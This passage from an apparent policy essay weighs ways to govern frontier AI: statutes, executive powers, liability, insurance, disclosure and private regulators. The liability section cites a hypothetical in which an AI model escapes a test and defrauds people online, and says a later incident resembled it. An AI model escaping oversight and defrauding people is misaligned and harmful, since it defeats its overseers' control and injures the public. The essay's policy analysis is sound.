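Supporters of a statute reply that presidents already have this power in a worse form. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026) attributes the improvised restrictions on Mythos to the lack of a law specifying who may block a model and when. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the White House's informal system may be worse, because it has no public standard, written reasons or right of appeal. He and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to legislate, but they favor different laws.

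A statute would help only if it replaced the informal powers. Otherwise a president could use the office against one company and export controls against another. The July FRONTIER Act would replace those powers only in part. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, Congress also can't count on an independent leader to resist the White House.

The Center for American Progress therefore wants public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override of any restriction. The courts are probably a better check than Congress, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto.

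### How positions changed in 2025 and 2026

The White House changed its position the most. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, moved against state AI laws that December, and asked Congress for a single national standard in March 2026. Ball recalls a leaked draft order from late 2025 that dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion".

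In May 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing future models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," as quoted in Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*. By mid-June the administration had issued Executive Order 14409 and the export-control letter to Anthropic.

Safety advocates disagree about how much to demand. In April, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommended avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to act later. In July, Charlie Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, also welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Americans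 for Responsible Innovation was much more critical of it.

Ball says that by June OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all expressed support for some form of private verification. By then, many of the people who had argued about licensing in 2023 were arguing about who should do the checking.

### Could liability and insurance replace a review?

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful without an agency telling it how. This works best when the victim can identify the cause and the company can afford the damages. A business that lost money because an AI agent deleted its records might have a good case. Someone infected with an engineered virus would have to show that a model helped the attacker, that its developer had been careless, and that the developer should be liable for another person's crime.

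Damage can also exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save the public an expected $500 million but the company only $50 million. Even with excellent courts, the company would lose money by adopting it.

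Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, since an insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurers lose nothing beyond the policy limit, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base their prices on. Nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident through a pool of about $16 billion. AI developers could do the same, but a pool of that size would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

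The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. This would make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money. The approach works only if a smaller accident happens first and reaches a court.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes reducing liability instead. A developer certified by a government-approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, but would remain liable for a loss of control. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Ball's example of a loss of control, in which an OpenAI model escapes a test and starts defrauding people online. An incident at Hugging Face a year later resembled this example. But Ball's plan would remove liability for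 much of the CBRN and cyber misuse that the Senate bill addresses, so the public would depend heavily on the certifiers.

### What could disclosure laws and existing agencies do?

Disclosure laws help when someone who reads the information can act on it. A hospital might avoid a model with a poor security record, and legislators might notice a pattern of accidents. Guha and colleagues favor incident reporting for this reason and because it requires relatively little of the government. But a company can't disclose a danger it hasn't looked for, and a warning published on the day of release doesn't stop an attacker from using the model.

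Disclosure also needs enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55 percent had violated federal rules on reporting results. The companies and universities responsible risked fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

Federal agencies already oversee many uses of AI. The FDA had authorized 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first in 1995. Guha and colleagues count at least eight federal agencies with some authority over AI and warn that a new "superregulator" would duplicate those agencies' work and understand hospitals, banks and employers less well than they do.

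The powers of existing agencies are a good argument against one agency for all of AI, but a much weaker one against the office in the 2024 Senate bill, which would examine only CBRN and cyber risks. Existing agencies can act against a biased hiring tool or an unsafe medical device, regulate laboratories, and prosecute hackers. But none has clear authority to keep a general-purpose model off the market because it might help someone make a pathogen.

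### Could private regulators compete?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the license of any that missed the targets. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act are partly based on this idea.

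Private regulators could pay high salaries and change their tests without waiting for a new federal rule. They would be suited to overseeing harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as data leaks or successful attempts to get around a safeguard.

Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge regulators by their results. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.2 percent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 90 percent chance of a perfect record (0.98^5), against 99 percent for the strict one. Companies would have good reason to choose the lax regulator if it was cheaper, and the government probably couldn't tell the two apart without examining their methods. That would require many of the experts the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

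### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts, and researchers could narrow them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How much do models help novices make weapons? | Larger laboratory trials with current models |
| How long does a restriction keep an ability out of attackers' hands? | Regular tests of open and closed models on the same unpublished tasks |
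| Do reviews drive out small developers? | Records of who applies, who gives up and how long each waits |
| Do early releases help defenders more than attackers? | Counts of flaws patched and exploited after each release |

Better evidence wouldn't settle who should bear the risk of error while the facts are uncertain. If the office wrongly blocks a model, its developer loses money and its customers lose a useful tool, but if nobody blocks a dangerous one, the people harmed may never have used it.

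Suppose reviews cost the country $5 billion a year in delays, and the disaster they might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The reviews would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of that disaster by half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate such a small change reliably, so whether reviews seem worthwhile depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive." On that principle, the public bears the risk until there is evidence of harm. Anderljung and colleagues would make developers of the most dangerous models show first that they had met safety standards, which puts more of the risk on the companies and their customers. Two people could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about who should bear the risk, particularly if one of them thinks strangers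 who never agreed to it deserve more protection than a company's profits.
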